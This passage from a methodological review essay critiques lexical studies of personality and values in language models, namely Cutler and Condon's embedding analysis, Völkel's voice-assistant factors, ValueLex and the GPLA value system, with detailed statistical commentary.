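Comparing the correlations directly gives more detail than comparing the factors that summarise them. The model's correlation had the same sign as the human raters' for 75 percent of the pairs. In most of the other pairs, the human correlation was too close to zero for its sign to be reliable. In 4.5 percent of all pairs, the human correlation was statistically significant and the model's had the opposite sign.

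Cutler and Condon later say that about 96 percent of the significant correlations agreed in sign. This seems mistaken because the 4.5 percent is a share of all the pairs, not just the significant ones. With 899 sets of ratings, a correlation must be at least about 0.086 to be significant at the level they used, and the median absolute correlation was 0.069. Fewer than half of the pairs were therefore significant, so at most about 91 percent of those agreed in sign.

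For each adjective, Cutler and Condon compared its 434 correlations with the other adjectives in the embeddings to the same correlations in the ratings. The two sets correlated 0.70 on average, so the model predicted about half of the variation in how an adjective's ratings correlate with those of other adjectives. The averages for the ten words that best defined each factor were as follows.

| Factor | Average agreement between embeddings and ratings |
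|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.82 |
| Extraversion | 0.78 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.75 |
| Emotional stability | 0.69 |
| Intellect | 0.65 |

This is impressive for a program that was given no ratings. It could help researchers choose words for a new study, for instance by showing which words are likely to duplicate each other. The approach could also predict correlations between questionnaire items, and Cutler and Condon propose extending it to phrases and sentences.

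### Meaning or personality?

Embeddings and ratings could agree for either of two reasons. People may give similar ratings to words with similar meanings. Someone who considers herself kind will probably also call herself generous, and a model that has learned what the words mean will predict the correlation. Alternatively, kindness and generosity may really occur together in people, and writers may have noticed it. Both would produce much the same match, so the match does not show that the model captures how personality varies.

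Cutler and Condon conclude that most of the shared pattern in ratings is semantic, and they do not consider this a problem. In their view, the lexical hypothesis implies that personality and its vocabulary have the same structure. They distinguish this view from Shweder and D'Andrade's claim that raters rely on word meanings instead of what they know about a person.

But the lexical hypothesis, as Saucier and Goldberg describe it, is only that important differences acquire words. This does not imply that words with related meanings describe qualities that vary together, as the earlier example of piety, spirituality and cleanliness showed.

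The same dispute applies to the two missing factors, emotional stability and intellect. Cutler and Condon argue that the text behind the model provides a stronger signal than a survey, so the model's failure to recover these factors weakens the case for counting them among the main dimensions of personality. Peabody and Goldberg's 1989 study suggests another explanation, because meaning and ratings matched worst for emotional stability. People who are easily frightened may also be moody and easily hurt, even if those words are not especially close in meaning. If so, the missing factors are the ones for which ratings add the most information beyond meaning.

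Values would be a harder test than traits. "Kind" and "cruel" are opposites in meaning, and people who call themselves one seldom call themselves the other. Schwartz places achievement opposite benevolence, but "success" and "kindness" are not opposites in meaning, so a model could learn of that conflict only from text that describes it.

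## 2020 to 2024: word lists elicited for and from machines

Cutler and Condon used a language model to study words that describe people. Other researchers have applied the lexical method to machines. In 2020 one team collected the words people use to describe voice assistants, and in 2024 another asked language models to list their own values.

### How people describe Siri and Alexa

Researchers studying the personality of voice assistants mostly used the Big Five. Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues (2020), in *Developing a Personality Model for Speech-based Conversational Agents Using the Psycholexical Approach*, doubted that dimensions derived from words for people would suit a machine, since users had described chatbots with words such as "robotic". They collected new adjectives from three sources.

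| Source | Size | Distinct adjectives |
|---|---|---|
| Online survey asking for five adjectives for one assistant | 135 people | 228 |
| Interviews after using Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant in a laboratory | 30 people | 176 |
| App-store reviews of Google Assistant, Alexa and Cortana | 30,000 reviews | 383 |

The three sources together yielded 626 different adjectives. Only 28 appeared in all three and 493 appeared in just one, so a fourth source would probably have added many more, whereas a dictionary gives researchers a fixed list to work through.

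Völkel and colleagues then added Goldberg's 339 adjectives for people, which brought the total to 870. They removed slang, physical descriptions and strong evaluations such as "awesome". They also removed words for an assistant's effect on its user, so they kept "bored" but dropped "boring". Finally, they grouped synonyms using an online thesaurus, leaving 349 adjectives.

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 744 people in the United States rated the assistant they used most on each adjective, using a four-point scale from "untypical" to "typical". Factor analysis with oblique rotation gave ten factors, which accounted for 49 percent of the variance.

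| Factor | Some defining adjectives |
|---|---|
| Confrontational | Abusive, deceitful, cruel |
| Dysfunctional | Lazy, forgetful, inoperable |
| Serviceable | Informative, accurate, helpful |
| Unstable | Nervous, depressive, temperamental |
| Approachable | Peaceful, gentle, fair |
| Social-Entertaining | Humorous, playful, funny |
| Social-Inclined | Agreeable, willing, kind |
| Social-Assisting | Pragmatic, scrupulous, diplomatic |
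| Self-Conscious | Assertive, creative, proud |
| Artificial | Synthetic, robotic, fake |

These factors do not match the Big Five. Words for agreeableness appear in several of them, Dysfunctional mixes human failings with technical ones, and nothing in the Big Five corresponds to Artificial.

But all the raters were human, and they rated only three products. Differences between three assistants can produce at most two dimensions, so most of the ten must come from differences in the users' experiences or in how they filled in the form. Confrontational even had a positive correlation of 0.27 with Social-Assisting, perhaps because some people called many adjectives typical. The result is a taxonomy of opinions about voice assistants, which could help a designer but does not show how the assistants themselves differ.

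### Asking models for their values

In *Beyond Human Norms*, Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024) collected value words from language models. Their procedure, ValueLex, assumes that the lexical hypothesis holds for models, meaning that the values that matter in a group of models appear as single words in the models' language.

Biedma and colleagues used more than 30 models, including GPT-4, and ran each one with various sampling settings. These included temperature, which makes unlikely words more or less frequent in the output, and top-p, which rules out the least likely ones. They counted each combination of model and settings as a separate respondent, which gave them 525, although it is doubtful that a change of settings creates a distinct respondent.

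They wrote 15 prompts, such as "List the words that most accurately represent your value system." Eight tell the model that it is a language model, and four more ask about the values behind its "responses" or its "operational framework". The other three give no such hint. A person asked to name what guides their responses will probably think of accuracy before family, so the wording may have shaped the results, as Boyd's instructions shaped some of his themes.

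Biedma and colleagues then used matching rules and GPT-4 to pick out the value words from the answers. The models produced 43,884 words, which the researchers reduced to 197 distinct terms. They used factor analysis to find terms that tended to occur together and chose the number of dimensions from the eigenvalues, but report neither the eigenvalues nor the loadings.

Next they grouped the terms by meaning with k-means, an algorithm that sorts embeddings into a chosen number of clusters so that each embedding lies close to its cluster's average. Finally, GPT-4 named the clusters.

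Unlike the respondents in a classical lexical study, the models did not rate every word. The data record only which words appeared in an answer, and this can reverse a correlation. Suppose that in 100 answers "honesty" appears 40 times and "truthfulness" 40 times, but only 4 answers contain both, because a model that has listed one has little reason to add the other. Chance alone would put both words in 16 answers. The correlation is

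(0.04 − 0.16) / (0.4 × 0.6) = −0.5

If people rated the importance of both words, their ratings would almost certainly correlate positively. K-means can regroup the synonyms, but it does so by similarity of meaning. The final ValueLex groups therefore combine covariation with similarity of meaning, and a reader cannot tell how much each contributed.

### Competence, Character and Integrity

The procedure gave three dimensions, each with two subdimensions.

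| Dimension | Subdimension | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Self-Competent | Accuracy, improvement, completeness, knowledge |
| Competence | User-Oriented | Helpful, factual, cooperativeness, informative |
| Character | Social | Friendliness, empathetic |
| Character | Idealistic | Altruism, patriotism, environmentalism, freedom |
| Integrity | Professional | Confidentiality, explainability, accessibility |
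| Integrity | Ethical | Unbiased, justice |

Most of the models had undergone instruction tuning or alignment, which is training meant to make a model's output fit what people want, after pretraining. Biedma and colleagues also applied the procedure separately to models that had only been pretrained.

| | Main analysis | Pretrained models only |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 525 | 183 |
| Words produced | 43,884 | 11,652 |
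| Distinct terms | 197 | 564 |
| Dimensions | Competence, Character, Integrity | Change, Conservation, Transcendence, Enhancement |
| Examples of terms | Accuracy, fairness, user-friendly | Religion, family, money, marriage |

Biedma and colleagues infer that pretrained models have much more diverse values than fine-tuned ones, but the counts are hard to interpret. Ye and colleagues, who later reused the ValueLex data, count 745 distinct values from the fine-tuned models alone. If that is the number before the final reduction, the comparison with 564 is fair only if the pretrained models' words were reduced in the same way.

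The difference in content is more convincing. When asked to list its values, a pretrained LLaMA model gave family, happiness, work, money and faith, among others, while an aligned Baichuan model gave respect, accuracy, fairness, kindness and efficiency. A pretrained model continues text in a likely way, and most lists of values in its training text are people's, but further training evidently changes what a model lists.

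The models included four pairs, each made up of the pretrained and chat versions of the same LLaMA 2 or Baichuan model. Comparing the words within each pair would have isolated the effect of further training better than pooling all the models did.

The pretrained models' four dimensions have almost the same names as the four broad groups in Schwartz's circle. Biedma and colleagues take this as a sign that these models absorbed human values from their training text. That may be true, but they had GPT-4 choose the names to avoid subjective bias. Its training text presumably included a great deal about Schwartz's theory, the leading theory of values, so it was likely to use his terms.

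### Fifty unfinished sentences

To measure how strongly a model holds each value, Biedma and colleagues adapted the Rotter Incomplete Sentences Blank, a psychological test from 1950 in which people are given the beginnings of sentences to complete. Such tests are meant to reveal feelings that people would not report if asked directly. The new version has 50 beginnings, including "My greatest fear", "Other LLMs" and "My data".

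GPT-4 scored each completion from 0 (in conflict with the value) through 3 (neutral) to 6 (in agreement with it). Biedma and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them. They also scored a small set of completions by hand, and the quadratic weighted kappa between the human scores and GPT-4's was 0.8. This means that the squared differences between the two sets of scores added up to a fifth of what chance would produce.

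GPT-4's interpretations of the completions were thus much like people's. But a completion can express a value without showing that the model holds it. Tulu 2, an instruction-tuned model, completed "I" with a statement about liking to read books in its free time. It has no free time, so it was producing what a person might write. Other beginnings almost determine the value expressed, since few completions of "Being transparent" or "Feeling empathy" will be hostile to transparency or empathy. Biedma and colleagues chose the beginnings partly for their potential to elicit all the dimensions they had already found.

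The models scored highly on Competence, and larger models scored higher still, with slightly lower scores on the other dimensions. Pretrained models had neutral scores, perhaps only because their output was irrelevant to values. A pretrained LLaMA 2, for example, completed "I" with a question about upgrading computer memory. It is odd to credit these models with a rich, human-like value system based on their word lists when the same study finds no value orientation in their sentences. Both results make sense if the lists reflect the models' training text rather than any preference of their own.

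### How non-human are the values?

Biedma and colleagues conclude that models have a "structured, albeit non-human, value system", but the evidence also fits a more modest explanation. Developers train assistants to be helpful, accurate and unbiased, and often train them in how to describe themselves. A model that lists "accuracy" when asked which virtues it esteems "as an LLM" may just be repeating that description. Biedma and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that the values "reflect explicit human expectations".

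Many terms in the ValueLex vocabulary also describe a good product. Three of them, "informative", "helpful" and "user-friendly", helped define Serviceable, a factor that Völkel and colleagues found in people's ratings of voice assistants. The values that models list are thus partly the qualities that users had listed for a good assistant. To show that a word describes more than a good product, a researcher could test whether models that list "fairness", for example, treat people more fairly than models that do not.

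Biedma and colleagues also state that research on human values starts from theory rather than from the lexical hypothesis. That is true of Schwartz, whom they cite, but they overlook the lexical studies of values that began in Estonia in 2002. As a result, they compare their dimensions only with Schwartz's values and with Moral Foundations Theory, which traces moral judgement to five innate bases such as care and loyalty. The Dutch and Spanish lexical studies both found a factor named Competence, which in the Spanish study included "being efficient". The most prominent of the values that Biedma and colleagues present as non-human looks similar to this factor.

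Their comparison with Schwartz is also questionable. They find elements of his achievement and power values in Competence, but Schwartz defines achievement as success by social standards, and a model that lists "accuracy" is naming a quality of its answers. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of such research, reports that models tend to favour universalism, benevolence, conformity and security on Schwartz's scheme and to oppose power and achievement. Competence's high scores would be hard to explain if it contained those last two values.

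*Value Compass Benchmarks* (2025), a platform for evaluating models, nevertheless includes the taxonomy's three dimensions under the heading "LLMs' Unique Value System".

### Three missing values

In 2025, Ye and colleagues criticised ValueLex and proposed a method that infers values from models' answers to other questions. They argue that direct questions invite socially desirable answers and miss values that emerge only in particular situations. They also doubt that sampling settings alone produce respondents with different values.

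As evidence that the vocabulary is incomplete, they report that it lacks achievement, self-direction and hedonism, three of Schwartz's ten values. They treated a value as missing if every ValueLex word had a cosine similarity to it below 0.53, where 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction.

This test compares single words with abstract labels. Schwartz's self-direction includes creativity and freedom, and both words appear in the ValueLex results, even if neither is close enough to the label "self-direction" to match it. Hedonism seems to be a more genuine gap, but that is a fault only if models value pleasure. Ye and colleagues found hedonism in models' advice to users, such as a suggestion to consider how enjoyable life in a new city would be. The example shows that different questions elicit different words, but it doesn't show whether those words express the model's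 values or the user's, because a model can give that advice simply because the user wants to enjoy life.

Their second test examined the correlations by assigning each ValueLex word to the most similar of Schwartz's ten values and calculating how often words for different values occurred in the same answer. If co-occurrence reflected how values are related, neighbours on Schwartz's circle should have appeared together more often than opposites. Apart from power and achievement, the values generally did not follow this pattern.

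The second test requires words for all ten values, although the first found no adequate words for three of them. Those three values appear in 24 of the 45 possible pairs, so more than half the correlations rest on poor matches. One of the three is achievement, which is in the only pair that fit the circle.

Still, the criticism of co-occurrence seems right. Neighbouring values are often similar in meaning, so a model that has listed "honesty" may leave out "truthfulness" as redundant. Co-occurrence would then be lowest between neighbouring values, where the circle predicts it to be highest.

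### Should a model's values form a circle?

The second test also assumes that Schwartz's circle is the correct result. The evidence for the circle comes from people, beginning with 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries, as *Whose Values?* (2025) notes. Schwartz explained the conflicts between values by how people live. For instance, he argued that pursuing success takes time away from helping others. A language model has no career or family, so there is no obvious reason why its values should conflict in the same way.

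However, models can reproduce the circle under some conditions. In *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) found that agreement with human data depended on the prompt. Agreement was good with their Value Anchoring technique, in which the prompt tells the model which value to hold, for example by having it answer as an assistant that wants to be ambitious and successful. In *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026), all the models given values in this way showed the same circular pattern on one of Schwartz's questionnaires.

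Assigned values probably help because they make the respondents differ. If nearly every model favours benevolence and rejects power, the restricted range of scores will weaken the correlations. ValueLex assigned no values to counteract this.

Schwartz's circle of values also appears inside models. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) identified two directions in a model's activations for each of Schwartz's ten values, one from when the model expressed the value unprompted and one from when a prompt asked for it. It then separated what the two directions shared from what differed. In a PCA, the shared parts grouped the values much as Schwartz's theory predicts, but the parts that differed did not form a circle. Two components accounted for 72.5 percent of the variance in the shared parts.

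A simple explanation for these results is that models have learned from text which values people consider compatible. If so, a circle shows that a model has learned how human values are related, and the model need not have conflicting motives of its own. The failure to find a circle in the ValueLex lists also does not prove that the lists misrepresent the models.

More seriously, such lists can hardly reveal conflicts between values. Biedma and colleagues report that Competence and Character do not conflict in models as achievement and benevolence can in people, and suggest this is because models lack personal motives and a social life. But a model can list both "accuracy" and "empathy" without giving up either, even if its values conflict in use. If someone asks for a neighbour's private phone number, for example, the model cannot both be informative and protect confidentiality, two values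 in the ValueLex taxonomy. To find such conflicts, researchers would have to study what models do when they cannot satisfy both values.

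## 2025: a value system computed from what models write

Ye and colleagues analysed what models write when people ask them for advice, rather than asking models to list their values. Their Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach (GPLA), presented at a computational linguistics conference in 2025, extracts a vocabulary of values from this text, scores models on each value, and computes five factors from the scores. Language models replace the judges who select the words and the people who supply the ratings.

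### The case against doing it by hand

Ye and colleagues find five faults in the manual method. Compiling and refining a word list takes much labour. Dictionaries poorly cover values that are not expressed as single words. Researchers have no clear criterion for deciding which words to keep. Self-reports are biased and hard to collect at scale. The method cannot adapt to changing values or to a particular context.

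The 2012 Spanish study, with its hurried ratings and cuts made by one person, supports most of these criticisms. The last is less convincing, because psychologists have made separate taxonomies for several languages, which shows that the manual method can adapt, though slowly.

### From text to 123 values

The vocabulary comes from four collections of text by language models. The first, ValueBench, contains answers to requests for advice that researchers adapted from psychological questionnaires. The second comes from earlier work by the same team. The third, BeaverTails, comes from AI safety research, and the fourth is the ValueLex word list.

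| Collection | Statements | Value labels | Distinct values |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueBench | 11,928 | 37,526 | 330 |
| Earlier work by the team | 24,179 | 62,762 | 361 |
| BeaverTails | 10,008 | 21,968 | 395 |
| ValueLex | – | 5,151 | 745 |
| Total | – | 127,407 | 1,183 |

The process starts with a parser, a language model that breaks longer texts into short statements. Each statement should express one value of the author and make sense on its own. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024) developed the parser in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* by giving GPT-3.5 Turbo a definition of such statements and a worked example. Four graduate students checked 88 statements that it had extracted from blogs. On average they agreed that 90 percent expressed a value and described the author accurately, and that 88 percent made sense on their own. The blogs were written by people,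 so the students did not check how well the parser handles text written by models.

A second model, Kaleido, then names the values behind each statement. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained it on 218,000 labels from GPT-4, which had named the values, rights and duties at stake in 31,000 situations that people had described, such as telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings. The system they built on Kaleido generates 100 candidates for a situation, discards those with low relevance scores and removes near-duplicates.

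The two figures that Ye and colleagues cite as evidence that Kaleido is reliable describe the GPT-4 labels it was trained on. All three annotators accepted 91 percent of the values GPT-4 listed, and annotators pointed out missing ones only 0.35 percent of the time. The evidence on Kaleido itself is more mixed. People preferred the lists from its three-billion-parameter version to GPT-4's 55.5 percent of the time, but its relevance scores correlated only 0.25 to 0.31 with the share of people who considered a value relevant. Sorensen and colleagues point out that they had in effect trained Kaleido to predict whether GPT-4 would name a value, rather than what share of people would consider it relevant.

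The last step removes duplicates. A program compares the values by the words they share and by the similarity of their embeddings, and when two overlap it keeps the more frequent one. This reduced the 1,183 distinct values to 123. Some near-synonyms remained, such as equity and equality, or timeliness and punctuality.

Frequency is at least an explicit criterion that another team could apply to get the same list. Ye and colleagues assume that frequent values are the important ones, but the lexical hypothesis does not imply this. The frequencies also depend on what people asked the models. ValueBench draws on 44 psychological questionnaires, so values that psychologists have often measured will tend to come up often. This makes the vocabulary more dependent on existing theories than one taken from a dictionary.

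Ye and colleagues reject ValueLex's direct questions as biased, yet 63 percent of their distinct values appear in it. ValueLex supplied only 4 percent of the labels, though, so the filter would usually have kept Kaleido's word when it had to choose between the two.

### How the models get their scores

Ye and colleagues next had a language model write 123 requests for advice, one for each value. Each request was supposed to involve a dilemma, such as whether to choose a career one loves or one that pays well. They gave every request to 33 models under 21 instructions each, which made 693 respondents. One instruction was neutral, and the other 20 told the model what to desire, so some of the correlations may reflect the instructions.

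That makes 85,239 answers. To score them, the team used Generative Psychometrics for Values (GPV), the method from its 2024 paper. The parser again extracts statements, and a third model, ValueLlama, compares each statement with each value. ValueLlama is a version of Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, which the team had trained further on questionnaire items and GPT-4's labels. It estimates how likely the statement is to be relevant to the value. If that probability exceeds 0.5 and the statement clearly supports or opposes the value, the score is

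score = P(support) − P(oppose)

Otherwise the statement does not count for that value. A respondent's score for a value is the average over the statements that count, and lies between −1 and 1.

An invented example can illustrate the whole process. Someone wonders whether to leave a secure job in insurance for a start-up, and the answer is, "Taking a chance now could pay off. Put aside six months' pay before you resign." In the actual study, the vocabulary and the scores came largely from different answers, but in this example the same answer is used at every stage.

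| Stage | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | Belief that taking a chance can pay off | Emphasis on saving before a risky change |
| Kaleido | Boldness, courage | Prudence, caution |
| Filter | Keeps boldness, the more frequent | Keeps prudence, the more frequent |
| Score for boldness | 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.8 | 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 |
| Score for prudence | 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 | 0.92 − 0.02 = 0.9 |
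| Score for punctuality | Not relevant | Not relevant |

The averages are 0.2 for boldness and 0.3 for prudence. After the model's other 122 answers are added, the two averages fill two cells in a table of 693 rows and 123 columns. PCA of that table puts boldness in a factor called Risk-Taking and prudence in one called Rule-Following.

In a classical study, each of the 693 respondents would have given its own ratings for boldness and prudence. Here ValueLlama makes all the ratings, so any error in how it associates values will affect every row. For instance, when a statement supports timeliness, ValueLlama will probably score it as supporting punctuality too, so the two columns will correlate whatever the respondents are like.

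Ye and colleagues made a similar point in 2024, when they compared GPV with two other ways of measuring 17 models on Schwartz's ten values. Questionnaires and ValueBench gave almost entirely positive correlations between the values, whereas GPV's correlations resembled Schwartz's circular arrangement. They suggested that GPV did better partly because ValueLlama had learned the correlations between values during training. They counted this as an advantage, but it is a serious problem for a study meant to discover how values correlate, because some of the correlations may come from the scorer. One way to find out how much the scorer contributes would be to have ValueLlama score a random mixture of statements from many models. If the same factors appeared, they could not be describing differences between the models.

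### How accurate is the scorer?

The team tested ValueLlama on 200 questionnaire items about 50 values that it had not seen in training. It judged relevance correctly in 90 percent of cases and support or opposition in 91.5 percent, compared with 79.8 and 87.5 percent for GPT-4 Turbo. Since 146 of the 200 items supported their value, a program that always answered "support" would have scored 73 percent on the second task. Questionnaire items are also easier to judge than a model's advice, because psychologists write them to express one value clearly.

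GPV did much worse when Ye and colleagues compared it with the Personal Values Dictionary on 791 blogs. If both methods measured the same ten values, their scores for each value should agree. The correlations averaged 0.07, ranging from almost zero for power and hedonism to 0.14 for achievement. Ye and colleagues call them "not strong" but in the expected direction, and argue that the dictionary misses context. In one example, it counted "money" towards power when the blogger had only picked some up. This criticism may well be fair, especially as the dictionary's own agreement with questionnaires was weak. But the bloggers had not completed a questionnaire, so the comparison could not show whether GPV was more accurate.

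### Five factors

In a PCA of the 693 rows, the eigenvalues levelled off at the fifth or sixth component. Ye and colleagues kept five components because they were highly reliable, and removed 31 of the 123 values to make the loadings clearer and the factors more reliable. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

| Factor | Number of values | Highest loadings | Alpha | Average correlation |
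|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Responsibility | 43 | Equity 0.890, empathy 0.885, teamwork 0.872 | 0.957 | 0.34 |
| Risk-Taking | 24 | Challenge 0.812, boldness 0.804, adventure 0.798 | 0.919 | 0.32 |
| Rule-Following | 15 | Realism 0.708, order 0.694, responsibility 0.682 | 0.842 | 0.26 |
| Self-Competence | 6 | Confidence 0.601, impact 0.527, proactivity 0.460 | 0.761 | 0.35 |
| Rationality | 4 | Objectivity 0.705, evidence-based 0.649, logic 0.618 | 0.722 | 0.39 |

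All five alphas exceed 0.7, the usual minimum, and Social Responsibility looks by far the most consistent. That impression comes from its length. Solving the standardised formula for the average correlation gives

r̄ = α / (k − α(k − 1))

The average correlation is 0.957 / (43 − 0.957 × 42) = 0.34 for the 43 values of Social Responsibility and 0.761 / (6 − 0.761 × 5) = 0.35 for the six values of Self-Competence, so the values within each factor are about equally strongly correlated. Rationality has the lowest alpha and the highest average correlation. If Social Responsibility had only four values with the same average correlation, its alpha would be 0.67, which is below the minimum.

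Social Responsibility is also hard to interpret as a single value. It includes democracy and empathy, but also accuracy, professionalism, work-life balance and multilateralism. A well-trained assistant will write favourably about most of these. The factor may therefore resemble the general tendency of human raters to call everything important, with some models writing more approvingly of good things than others.

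Three of the other factors resemble Schwartz's ten values, on which Ye and colleagues also scored the models. Risk-Taking correlated −0.78 with security, −0.72 with conformity and about 0.6 with both self-direction and stimulation, which matches Schwartz's opposition between openness and conservation. Rule-Following correlated 0.62 with security, and Self-Competence correlated 0.66 with achievement.

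Rationality was the only factor that did not correlate at 0.5 or higher with any of Schwartz's ten values. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that models' values diverge from people's, and suggest that models are often more rational. A simpler explanation is that Schwartz's list has no category for objectivity or evidence, so a measure of them would probably not correlate strongly with his values in people either. Renner's factor of Intellectualism, which came from German dictionaries, might have been a closer match, but Ye and colleagues compared their factors only with Schwartz's values.

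The paper also reports that its factors form a circle, with Risk-Taking opposite Rule-Following. Five factors can be arranged around a circle in only 12 ways, and nobody had predicted which one would appear. The circle is therefore much weaker evidence than the order of ten values that Schwartz predicted.

### Testing the structure

PCA finds components in any table, so Ye and colleagues followed it with confirmatory factor analysis (CFA), which tests a structure that researchers specify beforehand. Researchers assign each value to a factor and normally set its loadings on the other factors to zero. A program estimates the remaining loadings and the correlations between the factors, then checks how closely the model reproduces the observed correlations.

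In the model, the correlation between two values is the product of their loadings and the correlation between their factors. In the earlier four-word example, suppose kindness and helpfulness belong to one factor and success and wealth to another, all loadings are 0.77, and the factors correlate 0.17. The implied correlation is 0.77 × 0.77 = 0.6 within a pair and 0.77 × 0.17 × 0.77 = 0.1 between pairs. These match the correlations in the example, so the model fits perfectly. If a researcher instead pairs kindness with success and helpfulness with wealth, the model fails because no set of loadings can reproduce the correlations.

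Two indices summarise the fit. Both start from chi-square (χ²), which measures the total mismatch, and subtract the degrees of freedom (df), the mismatch expected from chance alone if the model is right.

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df of the model) / (χ² − df of a baseline)

RMSEA = √((χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1)))

The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with a baseline in which no values correlate. A CFI of 0.68 means that the factors remove 68 percent of the baseline's excess mismatch. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is based on the model's own excess mismatch, divided by the degrees of freedom and by N, the number of respondents. A perfect score is 0. Researchers usually want a CFI of at least 0.90 and an RMSEA of no more than 0.08, or 0.95 and 0.06 by stricter standards. These limits are conventions, and models with many variables often fall short of the CFI limit.

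| Structure | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| Five new factors | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Schwartz's four broad groups | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Schwartz's ten values | 0.23 | 0.11 |

The new system has the best CFI but the worst RMSEA. Ye and colleagues conclude that their system fits better, which is true of CFI and three other indices they report. But no system comes close to meeting the limit for either CFI or RMSEA, so these results do not confirm the structure.

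The comparison with Schwartz was also unequal. Testing his theory requires assigning each value, such as "punctuality" or "logic", to one of his groups. Ye and colleagues used an embedding model to choose the group closest in meaning. A poor fit could therefore mean that models do not follow Schwartz's structure, or that the embedding model assigned the values badly. Their own five groups came directly from the correlations. They took the proper precaution of deriving these groups from one half of the data and testing them on the other, but both halves probably contained answers from the same 33 models.

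The published figures suggest that the comparison was also unequal because the five-factor model covered 92 values and the model of Schwartz's four groups covered 123. Two of the other indices, AIC and BIC, penalise a model for each quantity it estimates. By their standard definitions, BIC exceeds AIC by k(ln N − 2), where k is the number of estimated quantities and N is the sample size. With N at 693, the published differences of 880 and 1,144 imply 194 quantities for the five factors and 252 for Schwartz's groups. A CFA estimates a loading and an error for every value, plus the correlations between factors, which gives 92 + 92 + 10 = 194 for 92 values and five factors, and 123 + 123 + 6 = 252 for 123 values and four factors.

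The Schwartz model apparently had to account for the 31 values that Ye and colleagues had removed from their own model for fitting poorly. AIC and BIC cannot fairly compare models of different sets of values. The removal may also help to explain why CFI and RMSEA conflict. Values that correlate with nothing tend to lower RMSEA because they give a model little to explain, but they contribute nothing to CFI.

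### Predicting safety

A taxonomy that fits imperfectly could still be useful, for example by helping to predict which models are safe. Ye and colleagues took models' safety scores from SALAD-Bench, a set of tests that includes harmful requests. They measured the values in the models' answers to its prompts and trained a simple classifier to predict from those values which of two models was safer.

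The five factors gave an accuracy of 87 ± 9 percent, against 81 ± 15 for Schwartz's four groups and 74 ± 16 for his ten values. The ± figures show how much accuracy varied when the researchers divided the models differently. They followed the design of their 2024 study, which trained the classifier on nine models, used four to choose the best version, and tested it on the remaining four. Four models make only six pairs, so the 6-point difference between the five factors and Schwartz's four groups is about a third of a pair per test, and chance could easily produce it.

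The 2024 study also shows that other taxonomies can do as well. Ye and colleagues reached 86 ± 14 percent accuracy with Geert Hofstede's Values Survey Module, a questionnaire for comparing national cultures. Its dimensions, which include masculinity and power distance, were not designed for machines. Adding Schwartz's ten values lowered the accuracy to 76 percent, even though the classifier then had more information. With only nine models to learn from, a classifier does better with few variables, which probably explains part of the gap between the five factors and Schwartz's ten values.

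Calling the result a "prediction" also overstates it, because the safety scores and the value scores both come from how models respond to SALAD-Bench prompts. A model that mentions the law when refusing to explain how to make a weapon will score high on both safety and Rule-Following for the same behaviour. A stronger test would measure a model's values in the ordinary advice it gives and use them to predict how it handles harmful requests.

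### Training a model towards the values

In the third test, Ye and colleagues used the values as a target for training. They took about 16,000 pairs of answers in which people had preferred one to the other. For each value, they looked for the score closest to those of the preferred answers and furthest from those of the rejected ones. They then trained a model to produce answers with those scores.

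| Target | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's ten values, original method | −1.52 | 2.15 |
| Schwartz's ten values, new method | −1.40 | 2.13 |
| Five new factors | −1.26 | 2.16 |

Higher is better in both columns. The new factors improved harmlessness by 0.14 and helpfulness by 0.03 compared with Schwartz's values under the same method. Switching methods without changing the values improved harmlessness by 0.12. Ye and colleagues give no margins of error, so it isn't clear whether these differences would hold if the training were repeated.

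The targets themselves raise doubts. For Schwartz's values, the target that Ye and colleagues calculated closely matches one that earlier researchers had set by hand for eight of the ten values, but hedonism went from 0 to 1, the highest possible score, and achievement from 1 to 0. Ye and colleagues still describe the overall match as close. Among the new factors, the target for Self-Competence was also 1, although the safety classifier had treated it as the strongest sign of an unsafe model. People may like confident answers that are not especially safe, which would make the two results compatible. But a developer who trained a model towards this target would be strengthening a trait that the same study associates with danger.

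### Forty-seven values in a conversation

To show that their vocabulary was comprehensive, Ye and colleagues applied it to 512 real conversations between people and models. They chose four kinds of conversation that seemed likely to involve values, such as discussing fictional characters or improving a business strategy. GPV detected at least six of the 123 values in every conversation, and 47.6 on average. Schwartz's ten values covered only 93 percent of the conversations.

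The high number is better evidence that the detector is too sensitive than that its coverage is good, as the team believes. A typical conversation about a business plan is unlikely to express 39 percent of the values in the vocabulary. When the team built the list, Kaleido attached only two or three values to each statement. At that rate, a conversation would need at least 15 statements, with no value repeated, to reach 47.6.

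False alarms add up quickly when a detector checks each statement against 123 values. Suppose it wrongly marks one value in 20 as relevant, independently for each statement. After ten statements, it would have marked about 123 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰) ≈ 49 values in a conversation that expressed none of them. Ye and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate for this test, so the true figure could be lower. But when they trained ValueLlama on questionnaire items, they drew the irrelevant values at random. Most of the resulting examples were probably easy, like learning that a sentence about punctuality is unrelated to democracy, and gave the model little practice at harder distinctions, such as between punctuality and diligence.

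The same detector supplied the scores for the PCA. If it marks many loosely related values as relevant to one statement, their scores will be correlated. This would produce large factors full of favourable words, and Social Responsibility looks like one.

The comparison with Schwartz is weak evidence in any case, because a list of 123 specific terms will match more conversations than ten broad ones, however well either list was chosen. Counting matches also cannot reveal values missing from the list, and someone would have to read the conversations to find those.

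### What became of the five faults

GPLA removes most of the manual labour. It can compile, filter and score a vocabulary from a given set of texts without a panel of judges or hundreds of volunteers. Researchers still decide how many factors to keep, which values to drop and what to call the results. The method also relies on earlier human work, since psychologists wrote the questionnaire items behind ValueBench and ValueLlama.

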